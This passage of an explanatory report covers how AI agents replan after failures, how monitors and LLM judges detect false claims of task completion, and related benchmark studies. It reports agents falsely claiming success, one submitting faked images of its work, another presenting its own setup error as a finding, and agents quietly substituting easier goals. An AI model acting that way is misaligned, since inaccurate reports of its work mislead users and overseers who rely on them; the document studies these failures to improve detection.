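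A study of one system can show that a failure is possible, how it unfolded and how long it went unnoticed, but not how common such failures are elsewhere. Wu acknowledges that his own close attention may explain why a person, rather than a program, found most of the incidents. The study omits failures that nobody had found by the time it ended, so some may have lasted longer than 60 days.

The checks described above can also fail silently. For months, 67 checks in Wu's system passed without testing anything, because the program that ran them read their code from the wrong field and executed empty text. Wu found this when he deliberately broke something to try out a new check and the check still passed. A shop could test its safeguard the same way, by hiding an unshipped order in a test account and confirming that the harness doesn't let the agent report success.

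## Replanning after a detected failure

Once the harness finds a fifth charge in the shop's payment records, it or the agent must decide what to do about order 5, and a poor decision can hide the failure again.

### Five possible responses

| Response | What the agent does | In the orders job | When it is a poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Repeats the failed step unchanged | Calls the refund tool again after a timeout | The cause persists, or the first call did go through |
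| Repair | Keeps the plan and changes only the broken part | Adds "cancel order 5" and "refund order 5" | The rest of the plan contains the same mistake |
| Plan afresh | Makes a new plan from the present state | Reads the account from another source and works out what remains | The new plan leaves out part of the goal |
| Ask | Puts a question to the user | Asks whether store credit will do, because the card has expired | The user can't know the answer |
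| Stop and report | Ends the run and lists what is unfinished | Reports that a fifth order exists and that no tool can open it | The agent could easily have finished the job |

The right response depends on the cause of the failure. Retrying often resolves a timeout but won't fix a missing permission. Before retrying a payment or refund, the agent should check whether the first attempt took effect, because it may have gone through despite the timeout. If the agent stops and reports the failure accurately, the user at least knows that the goal wasn't met.

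### Repairing a plan or starting again

PLANEX reused the old plan wherever its triangle table allowed and otherwise called STRIPS for a new one. In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) compared the worst-case difficulty of reusing a plan with that of generating a new one, and found no provable gain in efficiency from reuse. They also showed that "conservative" modification, which keeps as much of the old plan as possible, can be strictly harder than planning from scratch. Intuitively, a conservative planner must find a working plan and also establish that no other working plan keeps more of the old one.

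In practice, repair often does better than the worst-case analysis suggests. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared adapting the old plan with replanning from scratch. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) reports that repair produced new plans faster and with fewer revisions in those experiments. The worst-case analysis concerns the hardest problems that could arise, whereas many real disruptions leave most of a plan intact.

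In this literature, stability means how similar the new plan is to the old one. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* presents the first method guaranteed to find the plan closest to the old one. Stability matters when other people have already acted on the old plan. If the warehouse has set aside a replacement pair of shoes for order 3, a new plan that refunds the order instead will waste that work.

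For silent failures, however, stability has a drawback, because a repair that preserves most of a plan also preserves its omissions. If the refund on order 4 fails, the smallest repair is to issue it again, which wouldn't lead the agent to the omitted order 5. Planning from scratch gives the agent another chance to find order 5, as long as it goes back to the customer's request instead of relying on the same faulty list.

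### One round of replanning on live websites

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, studied replanning on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the GameStop nearest to a given zip code and setting it as the home store. Their agent works in three layers:

1. **Planning.** A language model breaks the task into subgoals.
2. **Execution.** The model turns each subgoal into clicks, typing and page visits. A postcondition check, also by a language model, then decides whether the subgoal's intended effect holds.
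3. **Replanning.** If a subgoal still fails after several attempts, the model decides whether the old plan can be saved. It then either continues from the last completed subgoal or writes a new plan. The study allowed one round of this.

Aghzal and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by giving models plans based on human annotations. GPT-5-nano completed every subgoal in 38.5% of these plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. These are small, cheap models, and stronger ones may do much better, but these three failed most of the tasks even with a sound plan. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and when it went directly to a web address, the page didn't exist 32% of the time.

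When the models wrote their own plans, one round of replanning raised both subgoal completion and task success. Aghzal and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano's improvement as substantial, while Gemini gained little. A likely reason for the gain is that the agent had seen only the homepage when it wrote its first plan, but had explored the site before it wrote the second.

The contents of the new plans are less clear. Some agents wrote their plans in ordinary language and others in PDDL notation, with steps such as (filter_by_price "low"). No agent used a planning program. The language model wrote the steps first and then a file of preconditions and effects. Because it was instructed to make the file consistent with the plan, the file could not serve as an independent check.

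Another language model compared each plan with the human one. The share of human steps missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% before replanning to 14.5% afterwards. The human plans averaged about three steps, so this is a rise from roughly one missing step in 15 plans to nearly one in two.

The agents may have dropped requirements, or they may have correctly left out steps they had already completed. The second explanation seems likely because, under the replanning prompt, an agent that keeps its old plan should list only the remaining steps. The model that compares the plans has no record of what the agent has already done, so it would count a finished step as missing.

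The plans in ordinary language don't quite fit this explanation. Those agents should also have left out finished steps, but their share of missing steps hardly changed, from 4.2% to 4.0%. Perhaps they started over more often, which would fit the rise in steps with no human counterpart from 29.4% to 35.0%. Settling the question would require checking, at the moment of replanning, whether the effect of each omitted step was already present on the website.

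"Already completed" means only that a language model judged the subgoal complete. Aghzal and colleagues reviewed 50 of these judgements and agreed with 41. At that rate, if errors were independent, all the judgements on a three-step plan would be right about 55% of the time. A subgoal wrongly marked complete doesn't trigger replanning, and if a later failure does, the new plan leaves out a step that never took effect.

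The rise in subgoal completion is also ambiguous, because a plan with fewer requirements is easier to complete. Task success is the better measure because the judge compared the run with the original instruction. That judge was also a language model, and the researchers agreed with it in 43 of 50 cases.

### Checking each subgoal against the final goal

An agent that replans after a failure can lose track of why it was pursuing the failed subgoal. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping the agent's goals in a stack. The user's original instruction stays at the bottom, and the current subgoal is at the top.

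The system checks the top subgoal when it becomes active, after a failure and after a significant change in the environment. The check has two parts. Alignment is whether the subgoal still contributes to the original instruction, and readiness is whether the agent can pursue it now. The result determines what happens next:

- If the subgoal is complete, the system removes it and returns to the one below.
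- If it no longer serves the instruction, the system abandons it and returns to the one below.
- If it is relevant but blocked, the system puts the missing prerequisite on top of the stack.
- Otherwise, the agent carries on.

After two consecutive failures on the same subgoal, a separate diagnosis step determines whether to add a prerequisite, retry or go back. Limits on how often each option can be used keep the agent from looping forever.

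In one task, an agent had to settle a shared dinner bill through the payment app Venmo. The first protected call failed because the agent hadn't logged in. The check found the subgoal relevant but blocked, so the system added "log in" to the stack, and the agent passed all ten tests. A plain ReAct agent, which kept making unauthorised calls and badly formed login attempts, passed one test.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps; ALFWorld, which has household tasks; and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The table gives success rates for ReAct, then for the Verify-Backtrack Loop.

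| Model | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.3% → 35.7% | 8.6% → 30.7% | 81.3% → 87.3% | 33.2% → 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% → 50.0% | 30.2% → 31.7% | 85.1% → 94.8% | 50.7% → 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.1% → 66.1% | 56.1% → 60.0% | 84.3% → 94.8% | 57.8% → 71.6% |

Every score improved, but by very different amounts. Qwen solved 128 of AppWorld's 417 challenge tasks, up from 36, while GPT-4o solved two more of the 168 normal tasks than before.

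The method needs both the check and the diagnosis. Without diagnosis, GPT-4o's success rate on the normal AppWorld tasks fell to 39.3%, well below plain ReAct. With the extra model calls, Qwen used twice as many tokens per run on the challenge tasks, but it solved so many more of them that tokens per solved task fell by 44%. On ScienceWorld, tokens per solved task rose by 71%.

These are success rates, so they don't show how many of the failed runs ended with a claim of completion. Keeping the customer's exact words at the bottom of the stack has the same limit as keeping them in Wang and colleagues' graph, because the model that performs the task also decides whether the confirmed refunds are enough. Going back to an earlier subgoal also doesn't undo any actions, so an agent that has already cancelled the wrong order has to make a new plan with that order cancelled.

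### Replanning only when something goes wrong

A ReAct agent in effect replans after every step. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites a study that questions whether this is necessary. The study, *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), compared agents that chose one tool call at a time with agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only after a failure.

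The tasks were questions that required several lookups, such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. Both kinds of agent received the same tools, examples and basic instructions, and when replanning, both had the question and all the results so far. They differed only in how often they replanned.

Full-plan and step-by-step agents had similar accuracy in most of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. On KQA Pro, a set of questions about a structured database, GPT-5-mini scored 90.1% with a full plan and 91.2% step by step. It used about 21,000 input tokens per question with the full plan and 97,000 step by step. Across all combinations, step-by-step agents used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens as full-plan agents.

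There were exceptions in both directions. On GrailQA, another database benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.5% with a full plan and 69.1% with step-by-step planning. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, Qwen3-235B scored 51.7% with a full plan and 61.5% with step-by-step planning. Otani and colleagues conclude that step-by-step planning has no consistent advantage, though the choice may still matter for particular models and tasks.

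Agents that planned one step at a time were more likely to get stuck than those that wrote a full plan. On the Wikipedia questions, Gemini repeated an identical tool call in 45.5% of cases when it worked step by step, but in 5.9% with a full plan. Otani and colleagues suspect that writing out all the remaining steps makes a model reconsider its approach, whereas choosing only the next step makes it more likely to try the same thing again.

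The saving depends on failures being visible. In this study, an agent replanned when a tool failed or returned nothing. A list of four orders with a success status meets neither condition, so an agent with a full plan would keep following it. A step-by-step agent would at least read the list before acting. That can matter, since Kaynar and colleagues found more fabrication on partial data when agents didn't write out their reasoning.

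Chen and colleagues see the study as a challenge to step-by-step planning as the default. They add that no one has yet cleanly tested whether the better method depends on how predictable the environment is. For jobs like the orders one, a sensible compromise is to plan in full but widen the trigger for replanning to include an incomplete list or an unmet postcondition.

### When intervening helps

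More triggers also mean more interruptions to runs that were going well. Whether a monitor that interrupts the agent does more good than harm depends on five quantities:

- *s*, the share of runs that succeed without the monitor
- *h*, the share of failing runs that it detects
- *r*, the share of detected failures that the agent then turns into successes
- *f*, the share of successful runs that it wrongly interrupts
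- *d*, the share of those interrupted runs that then fail

The monitor rescues a share (1 − *s*) × *h* × *r* of all runs and spoils a share *s* × *f* × *d*. It raises the success rate only if

(1 − *s*) × *h* × *r* > *s* × *f* × *d*.

Suppose the monitor detects 80% of failures and the agent recovers from 30% of the detected ones. Suppose also that the monitor interrupts 20% of good runs, and 40% of the interrupted runs then fail.

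| Success without the monitor | Rescued | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 points | 6.4 points | −1.6 points |
| 40% | 14.4 points | 3.2 points | +11.2 points |

The same monitor helps an agent whose success rate is below 75% and harms one whose rate is above it. At 80% success, the net effect would still be −0.4 points even if the monitor caught every failure. Halving the false alarms instead would bring the net effect to +1.6 points.

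Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found this problem in practice in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from a step whether the run would fail. The critic was accurate by the usual measure, rating a step from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, up to three times per run.

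The researchers tried four versions of this. The table gives the success rate without the critic, then with the best version.

| Model | HotpotQA (questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

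Vasudev and colleagues summarise the effects as −26 to +2.8 points. The 30-point drop on GAIA is larger, but that test had only 30 tasks. The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway.

All the observed harm came from interventions in the first two steps, on questions that the agent would otherwise have answered correctly almost at once. In one case, the agent immediately answered 1974, which was correct, but after three interventions it searched at length and gave the wrong answer, 2004. MiniMax more often ran out of steps. On HotpotQA, the share of its runs that ended without an answer, which is a visible failure, rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

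The warning told the agent only that its action might lead to failure and that it should reconsider, without any evidence about what was wrong. When the agent's own model wrote a more specific warning, Qwen still did worse than without any intervention, and MiniMax fell to 24.7%. This fits the broader finding, reported by Chen and colleagues, that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside evidence. An error message that names the invalid filter and lists the valid ones gives the agent much more information it can use. The results for this critic are therefore weak evidence about a monitor that can show the agent a fifth charge in the payment records.

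Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without the intervention. They measure recovery (*R*) as a share of all failing runs and disruption (*D*) as a share of all successful ones, so both rates already account for the detector's missed failures and false alarms. Intervention helps when the agent's failure rate exceeds *D*/(*R* + *D*). In their ALFWorld pilot, *R* was about 12% and *D* about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the rule correctly predicted a gain.

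If an agent succeeds on one task in ten, a pilot of that size provides only about five successes per run from which to estimate disruption. Some tasks also change from failure to success between two runs by chance, whatever the critic does. For Qwen on HotpotQA, picking the better of two ordinary runs would have raised success from 57% to 68%, which implies that running the agent again would "recover" about a quarter of its failures. Running the unmodified agent twice in the pilot would show how much of the apparent recovery and disruption is chance.

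The same figures suggest that letting the agent finish two runs and choosing the better one could work better than interrupting it. Even a critic that never made a mistake would have added only 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA, while perfect selection between two finished runs would have added 7 to 11. But two full runs are practical only if the task changes nothing or the agent can work on a copy, so this approach wouldn't suit an agent that issues real refunds for a shop.

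The inequality counts only successes, so it undervalues stopping and reporting. Suppose the monitor from the example is used with an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and whose failures are all silent. If the agent stops and reports whenever the monitor raises an alarm, successful runs fall from 80% to 64%, but silent failures fall from 20% to 4%. When the agent reports that a job is done, it is right 94% of the time instead of 80%. Whether that is worth the extra work for the shop's staff depends on how much harm an unnoticed failure does.

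### When the new plan serves an easier goal

Replanning can itself cause a silent failure. Suppose the refund on order 4 keeps failing because the customer's card has expired. The agent writes a new plan to cancel order 4 and issue store credit. Every step succeeds, every postcondition holds, and the agent reports that it has dealt with the orders, even though the new plan omits the refund the customer asked for.

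Substituting a weaker goal removes the obstacle. Any plan that achieves the full goal also achieves the weaker one, but some plans achieve only the weaker one, so a planner that is allowed to weaken the goal will usually find a plan sooner. If the monitor takes its conditions from the new plan, it will then report success even if the agent hasn't achieved the original goal.

Some recovery methods let an agent skip a failed subgoal. *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated household robot that first asks a language model whether the failed subgoal matters. If the answer is no, the robot skips it. Otherwise, the robot looks for a missing prerequisite and then for a workaround, such as using a different object.

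Skipping a failed step is often right. A robot that fails to wash a cup because the cup is already clean should move on. But the task in this test requires coffee in a clean cup. If the model wrongly decides that washing doesn't matter, the robot will serve coffee in a dirty cup and complete the rest of its plan without an error.

In the method's last stage, which handles such cases, the model compares the task with the state of the room and looks for what is missing. Using all the stages with GPT-4o raised success from 24.9% to 36.5% in rooms from the training data and from 22.1% to 31.2% in new ones. However, Farag and colleagues run the last stage only when the robot has finished its plan and the task is still unsuccessful. A shop's agent isn't told whether its task has succeeded, and if it were, most of the problem of silent failure would already be solved.

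Substitution can also happen without anyone deciding on it. Aghzal and colleagues' web agents sometimes escaped a dead end by running a Google search, which could take them off the site the task specified. One looked up information on Wikipedia instead of ESPN. One of Liu and colleagues' tasks was to request $13 from someone called Stacy. An agent that reflected on its progress in free text, without a goal stack, sent her money instead, and the call succeeded.

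The remedy is to keep the original goal condition outside the plan, where the planner can read it but can't change it. The harness stores the condition before the run starts and tests it at the end, however many times the plan has changed. Only the user may change the condition, for example by deciding to keep order 4 after all. Storing the instruction's wording, as the Verify-Backtrack Loop does, preserves the request but leaves the agent to interpret it. A database query for orders that are active and unshipped is harder to reinterpret, though it would miss the store credit unless it also checked for refunds.

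Each time the agent replans, the harness can also use the stored condition to require one of four answers for each part of the goal: a fresh check shows that it already holds, a named step in the new plan will achieve it, the user has withdrawn it, or the agent will report it as unmet. This would have shown what happened to the missing steps in Aghzal and colleagues' PDDL plans. In the store-credit case, none of the first three answers would fit "order 4 is refunded", so the agent would have to ask the customer or report that the refund hadn't gone through.

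## Judging a finished run without an answer key

If a goal condition was stored before the run, the harness can test it at the end. Often nobody has written one, or no program can test it, and a reviewer has to judge the finished run from the available evidence. People can't read thousands of runs, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a run succeeded.

### Why checking might be easier than doing

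The argument for LLM judges is that checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but anyone who has the factors can multiply them and compare the result. Similarly, a model that can't reliably do a job might still reliably recognise whether the job is done. The orders agent has to find the right orders and issue six cancellations and refunds, while a checker needs only two database queries, one for active, unshipped orders and one for missing refunds.

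The argument has three premises:

1. The checker has access to the environment state, or to evidence that reflects it.
2. The checker knows the goal condition.
3. The checker's mistakes differ from the agent's.

All three are true of the multiplication. A judge that reads only the orders trajectory lacks access to the environment state, because order 5 is not in the record. It may also have the wrong goal condition if it takes "every order" to mean every order on the list.

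A judge catches fewer false reports of success when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent falsely reports success in 10% of runs, and a judge wrongly approves 10% of failed runs. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, only 1% of all runs are falsely reported as successes and then approved. If the judge misreads each task exactly as the agent did, it approves all of the false reports, and the figure stays at 10%.

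The difficulty of checking a run also depends on the kind of goal. If a customer wants a flight under $200, the checker only has to look at the flight the agent booked, but if she wants the cheapest flight, the checker has to search all the flights, which is most of the original job. The orders request is like the cheapest-flight request, because the checker must establish that the agent left nothing out. A database query makes this easy by searching every record.

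Checking some kinds of work takes much the same skills as doing it. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as 3D models and animations, and measures how often a paying client would accept an agent's work. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human reviewers with automated ones. After calibration on older models, the automated reviewers overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half, though they put the models in roughly the right order.

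To judge a 3D model, a reviewer has to open it in the right software and inspect it as a client would. Current agents do this poorly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, and only opening the model itself revealed this.

### How often agents claim success falsely

Advani tested judges that had only the record of a run. The main data were 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's software had compared each run's final state with the required one, so Advani knew that 8,146 runs had succeeded and 1,730 had failed.

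To identify the false successes, Advani searched the closing messages of the failed runs for two sets of phrases: claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and admissions or handovers, such as "unable to process" or a transfer to a human. A failure counted as a false success if its message matched only the first set, and as an honest failure if it matched only the second. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 that excluded the ambiguous cases.

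| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the result independently, which Advani suggests may discourage false claims. This is plausible, but telecom is the only domain with such a check, and it differs from the others in many other ways. The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action must have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

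The second dataset came from AppWorld, where agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so Advani didn't need to search for phrases. Only two of the four agent designs ever wrote "fail". Those two designs produced 1,879 failed runs with a status, and the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%). Counting their successful runs too, they wrote "success" 2,014 times and were wrong 71% of the time. They used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so current agents may do much better.

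### Judges and word counts

Advani then asked five language models to judge about 300 of the customer-service runs. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, and Advani converted these answers into a suspicion score. Some prompts included the full record, and some left out the closing message or all of the agent's messages. Others added a checklist or told the judge to go through the run turn by turn.

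The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The best score from any judge with any prompt was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message; with the message, it scored 0.58. GPT-4o scored between 0.46 and 0.55, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did no better than Sonnet. When the prompt included the benchmark's task specification, the best score was 0.63. The judges also rated false successes as more complete than honest failures, although both kinds of run had failed. The agent's own claim apparently had considerable influence on their ratings.

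Much simpler programs did better. One counted the words and pairs of adjacent words in a run, gave more weight to the rarer ones, and used logistic regression to estimate the chance of a false success. On tasks outside their training data, this program and two more complex classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. The second simplest of the three took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

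The classifiers transferred poorly between domains, however. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain brought the word-counting program's AUROC back up to 0.83. A shop would therefore need some runs of its own with known outcomes before it could use one of these classifiers.

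### Problems with the comparison

The choice of runs favours the classifiers and penalises any judge that trusts confident wording. Advani identified false successes by their confident closing messages, so every false success in the test has one, while a true success may end with any kind of message. A classifier can therefore score better by recognising the phrases used for labelling, and "has been", "successfully" and "refund of" were among the strongest signals for one classifier.

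Advani tried to rule this out. Removing the 30 strongest signals lowered AUROC by only 0.001, and a classifier trained without the closing messages still reached 0.92. But these scores match those from the easier test, in which the training data included other runs of the same tasks. The classifier may have recognised tasks that agents tend to fail. A better test would use unseen tasks and include only runs in which the agent claims completion.

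The AppWorld comparison has a more basic problem, because every run in the test had failed. The classifier, which scored 0.95, separated runs in which the agent wrote "success" from runs in which it wrote "fail", and reading the status field is enough to do that perfectly. The judges, the best of which scored only 0.54, had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was always "no". These scores therefore don't show how well either method distinguishes a false success from a true one. Including the 589 successful runs by the same agents would have allowed such a test.

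Advani also reports that a classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. When each flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the judge 13%. But the two test sets contained very different shares of false successes, which the published figures allow us to work out:

share of false successes = precision × share flagged ÷ recall.

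Precision is the share of flagged runs that are false successes, and recall is the share of false successes that the method flags. Recall therefore equals precision times the share of runs flagged, divided by the share of runs that are false successes. This is 0.50 × 0.10 ÷ 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier and 0.58 × 0.10 ÷ 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge. The two recall figures are not comparable, because the highest recall possible at a given flagging rate depends on how common false successes are. If 45% of runs are false successes, for example, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of the false successes.

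The judge still performs poorly after correcting for this. At that setting, it flagged about 13% of false successes and 8% of true ones. In a set with 7% false successes, flagging 10% of runs would catch roughly 16% of the false successes, still far below 72%.

However, the 72% is probably too high for new tasks. The classifier's precision and recall at the three published settings imply an AUROC above 0.9, which fits the 0.94 it scored on familiar tasks but not the 0.83 on unseen ones. If the suspicion scores of true and false successes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.83 means catching about 45% of false successes. The classifier would then catch about two to three times as many as the judge on new tasks.

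### What 100 reviews would find

Suppose a shop has 1,000 finished runs, 930 true successes and 70 false ones, and its staff have time to review 100. The table shows what they would find with each method. The figures for the judge and for unseen tasks are the estimates from above.

| How the shop picks the 100 runs | False successes found | False successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7 | 63 |
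| Best judge | about 11 | about 59 |
| Classifier, unseen tasks | about 32 | about 38 |
| Classifier, familiar tasks | about 50 | about 20 |

Even in the best case, half of the flagged runs are false alarms and 20 customers still have an undetected problem. But the review is worthwhile, because about 98% of the 900 unflagged runs are true successes, compared with 93% of the original 1,000.

Rarer failures make the flags less reliable. If only 4 of the 1,000 runs were false successes, close to the rate in the telecom domain, the same classifier at the same threshold would flag about 57 runs. Only about 3 of them would be false successes, so about 19 out of 20 flags would be false alarms.

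Neither method could reliably catch the failure in the orders run, because the run's text would look the same if the account really held only four orders. Advani recommends using the classifiers to choose which runs to review, and checking the environment directly where more is at stake. Whoever reviews a flagged run also needs access to the shop's records.

### Judges that can inspect the environment

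A judge can inspect an agent's work directly as well as read the record of the run. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, applies the term in its title to judges that reach a verdict through explicit checks, such as opening a file or querying the environment state. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes one that assessed an agent's work on a text-editing task. The judge read the agent's trajectory, then used tools to inspect the finished files. It correctly concluded that the agent's script ran without error and that its output matched the expected file across all one million rows.

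Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such access helps in *AJ-Bench*. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, or office software. For web research, the judge could search the web. For the other tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final environment for the judge to inspect.

Each judge's score is its F1, which combines precision (the share of approved results that were correct) and recall (the share of correct results that the judge approved) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). With tools, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so tool access let a weaker model match or slightly exceed a stronger one.

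These scores are less impressive than they look, because if half the runs in a set succeeded, a judge that approves everything gets an F1 of 67 (50% precision and 100% recall). Shi and colleagues aimed for roughly this balance in their file and database tasks. On the database tasks, which most resemble a shop's order system, tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 only from 65.5 to 67.3, about the same as approving everything. DeepSeek's rose from 66.3 to 72.7. The gains were much larger on PowerPoint tasks, where GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 45.1 to 76.3.

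Access therefore helps only if the judge looks in the right places. Shi and colleagues found that allowing more turns of interaction improved DeepSeek's verdicts on the tasks they tested, but more reasoning effort didn't reliably help either model. F1 doesn't weight missed failures separately, so these results don't show how many failed runs the judges approved.

When a check can be written as code, the code is usually more reliable than a judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 finished runs of software tasks, using the same checklist for both. The code read the exact state of the application and agreed with human reviewers on 113 runs. The judge had to infer much of the state from a partial view of the terminal and agreed with them on 95. Agreement on individual checklist items was much closer, at 97.3% for the code and 92.2% for the judge, but one wrong item can change the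 verdict on a whole run.

In the experiments on silent tool faults, too, a judge flagged most faulted runs once it had the results of extra queries. However, *Grounded but Not Immune* concludes that judges with access to the workspace are still susceptible to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A judge that starts by reading a confident closing message may look mainly for evidence that supports it. In the orders run, such a judge might look up orders 3 and 4 in the shop's database, find both refunds and stop.

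### Giving the judge specific criteria

Judges do much better when someone has already turned the goal into specific questions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a joint study in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested this on agents handling sensitive data in ordinary office tasks. For each task, the institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, phrased as facts where possible. For example, they preferred "No API keys were disclosed in any email" to a criterion about sensitive information in general.

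Human reviewers checked a sample of the verdicts and agreed with the judge on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's runs and 390 of 408 in South Korea's. The judge also usually detected when an agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. In one run, the agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached. The judge checked the tool call that sent the email, found no attachment and marked the criterion as unmet.

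The judges were given different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Advani's. Baek and colleagues gave their judge a list of criteria to check against evidence in the trajectory. Advani's judges mostly had to work out what success required and then give one verdict on the whole run. The agreement figures are also partly due to the agents meeting most of the criteria, since a judge that marked every criterion as met would have agreed with the humans much of the time.

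Specific criteria still leave room for interpretation. One task required the agent to summarise a project's issues while removing sensitive data. The agent read only the issues' titles, not their contents, where the sensitive data was. The judge gave it credit for keeping the data safe, but the human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent never had to remove anything. Baek and colleagues therefore recommend that people keep cross-checking the judge, especially when the stakes are high.

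For the orders job, the criterion "the agent refunded every unshipped order on its list" is specific and factual, but the failed run meets it. The criterion "the shop's payment records show no remaining charge for an unshipped order" would expose the failure, though the judge needs those records to apply it.

### Models judging their own work

Using the same model as agent and judge is convenient, but it makes the judge more likely to share the agent's mistakes. A model may also favour its own work, a tendency known as self-preference bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models showed no less of this bias and sometimes showed more.

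Preferring one report to another is different from approving a failed run. A model that prefers its own report for its style may still notice a missing refund when asked about it. The more serious risk is that the model judges the run with the same misunderstanding that caused the failure. Recent models still make enough mistakes for this to matter. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six of them on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

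*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, including a misunderstanding that a review by the same model could easily miss. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their limit on text output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

A reviewer that accepted the same setup would find the report consistent with its data. It would notice the error only if it checked whether the limit was reasonable, perhaps by repeating a few runs with a higher one. A judge from a different developer may be more likely to check this, but using a different model doesn't by itself guarantee independent errors. For example, two unrelated models given a list of four orders may both treat it as complete.

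### Measuring before claiming completion

An agent can also check its own work against an outside measurement before it claims to have finished. Rodrigues and colleagues studied this with four models that wrote code to build mechanical parts. In each condition, every model attempted each of 13 parts three times, for a total of 156 attempts.

In the simplest condition, the agent wrote its code once and received no feedback. It claimed completion in 153 of the 156 attempts, and about 55 of those claims were wrong. Only 22 of the wrong claims counted as silent failures, because the study's definition requires the part to be a valid solid. In the rest, the code didn't produce a valid solid, so an engineer would have discovered the problem when they tried to use the output. A user who relied only on the agent's message would have been misled by all of the wrong claims.

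In the second condition, the harness ran the code and returned measurements of the part, such as its volume and the position and depth of each hole. The output did not include the target values or whether the part passed. If the agent changed its code and claimed completion at the same time, the harness did not accept the claim until the agent had received measurements of the new version.

To see whether the measurements or the rule mattered more, the researchers also tested a version that returned the same measurements but accepted claims about unmeasured code. A fourth version divided the work between a planner, a coder and a checker, all using the same model. The checker received the measurements and decided whether the part was done.

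| Condition | Correct parts | Silent failures (of 156) | Completion claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 64.1% | 22 | 64.1% |
| Measurements, but not required before a claim | 64.1% | 14 | 67.6% |
| Measurements required before a claim | 77.6% | 5 | 96.0% |
| Separate checker with measurements | 61.5% | 4 | 95.5% |

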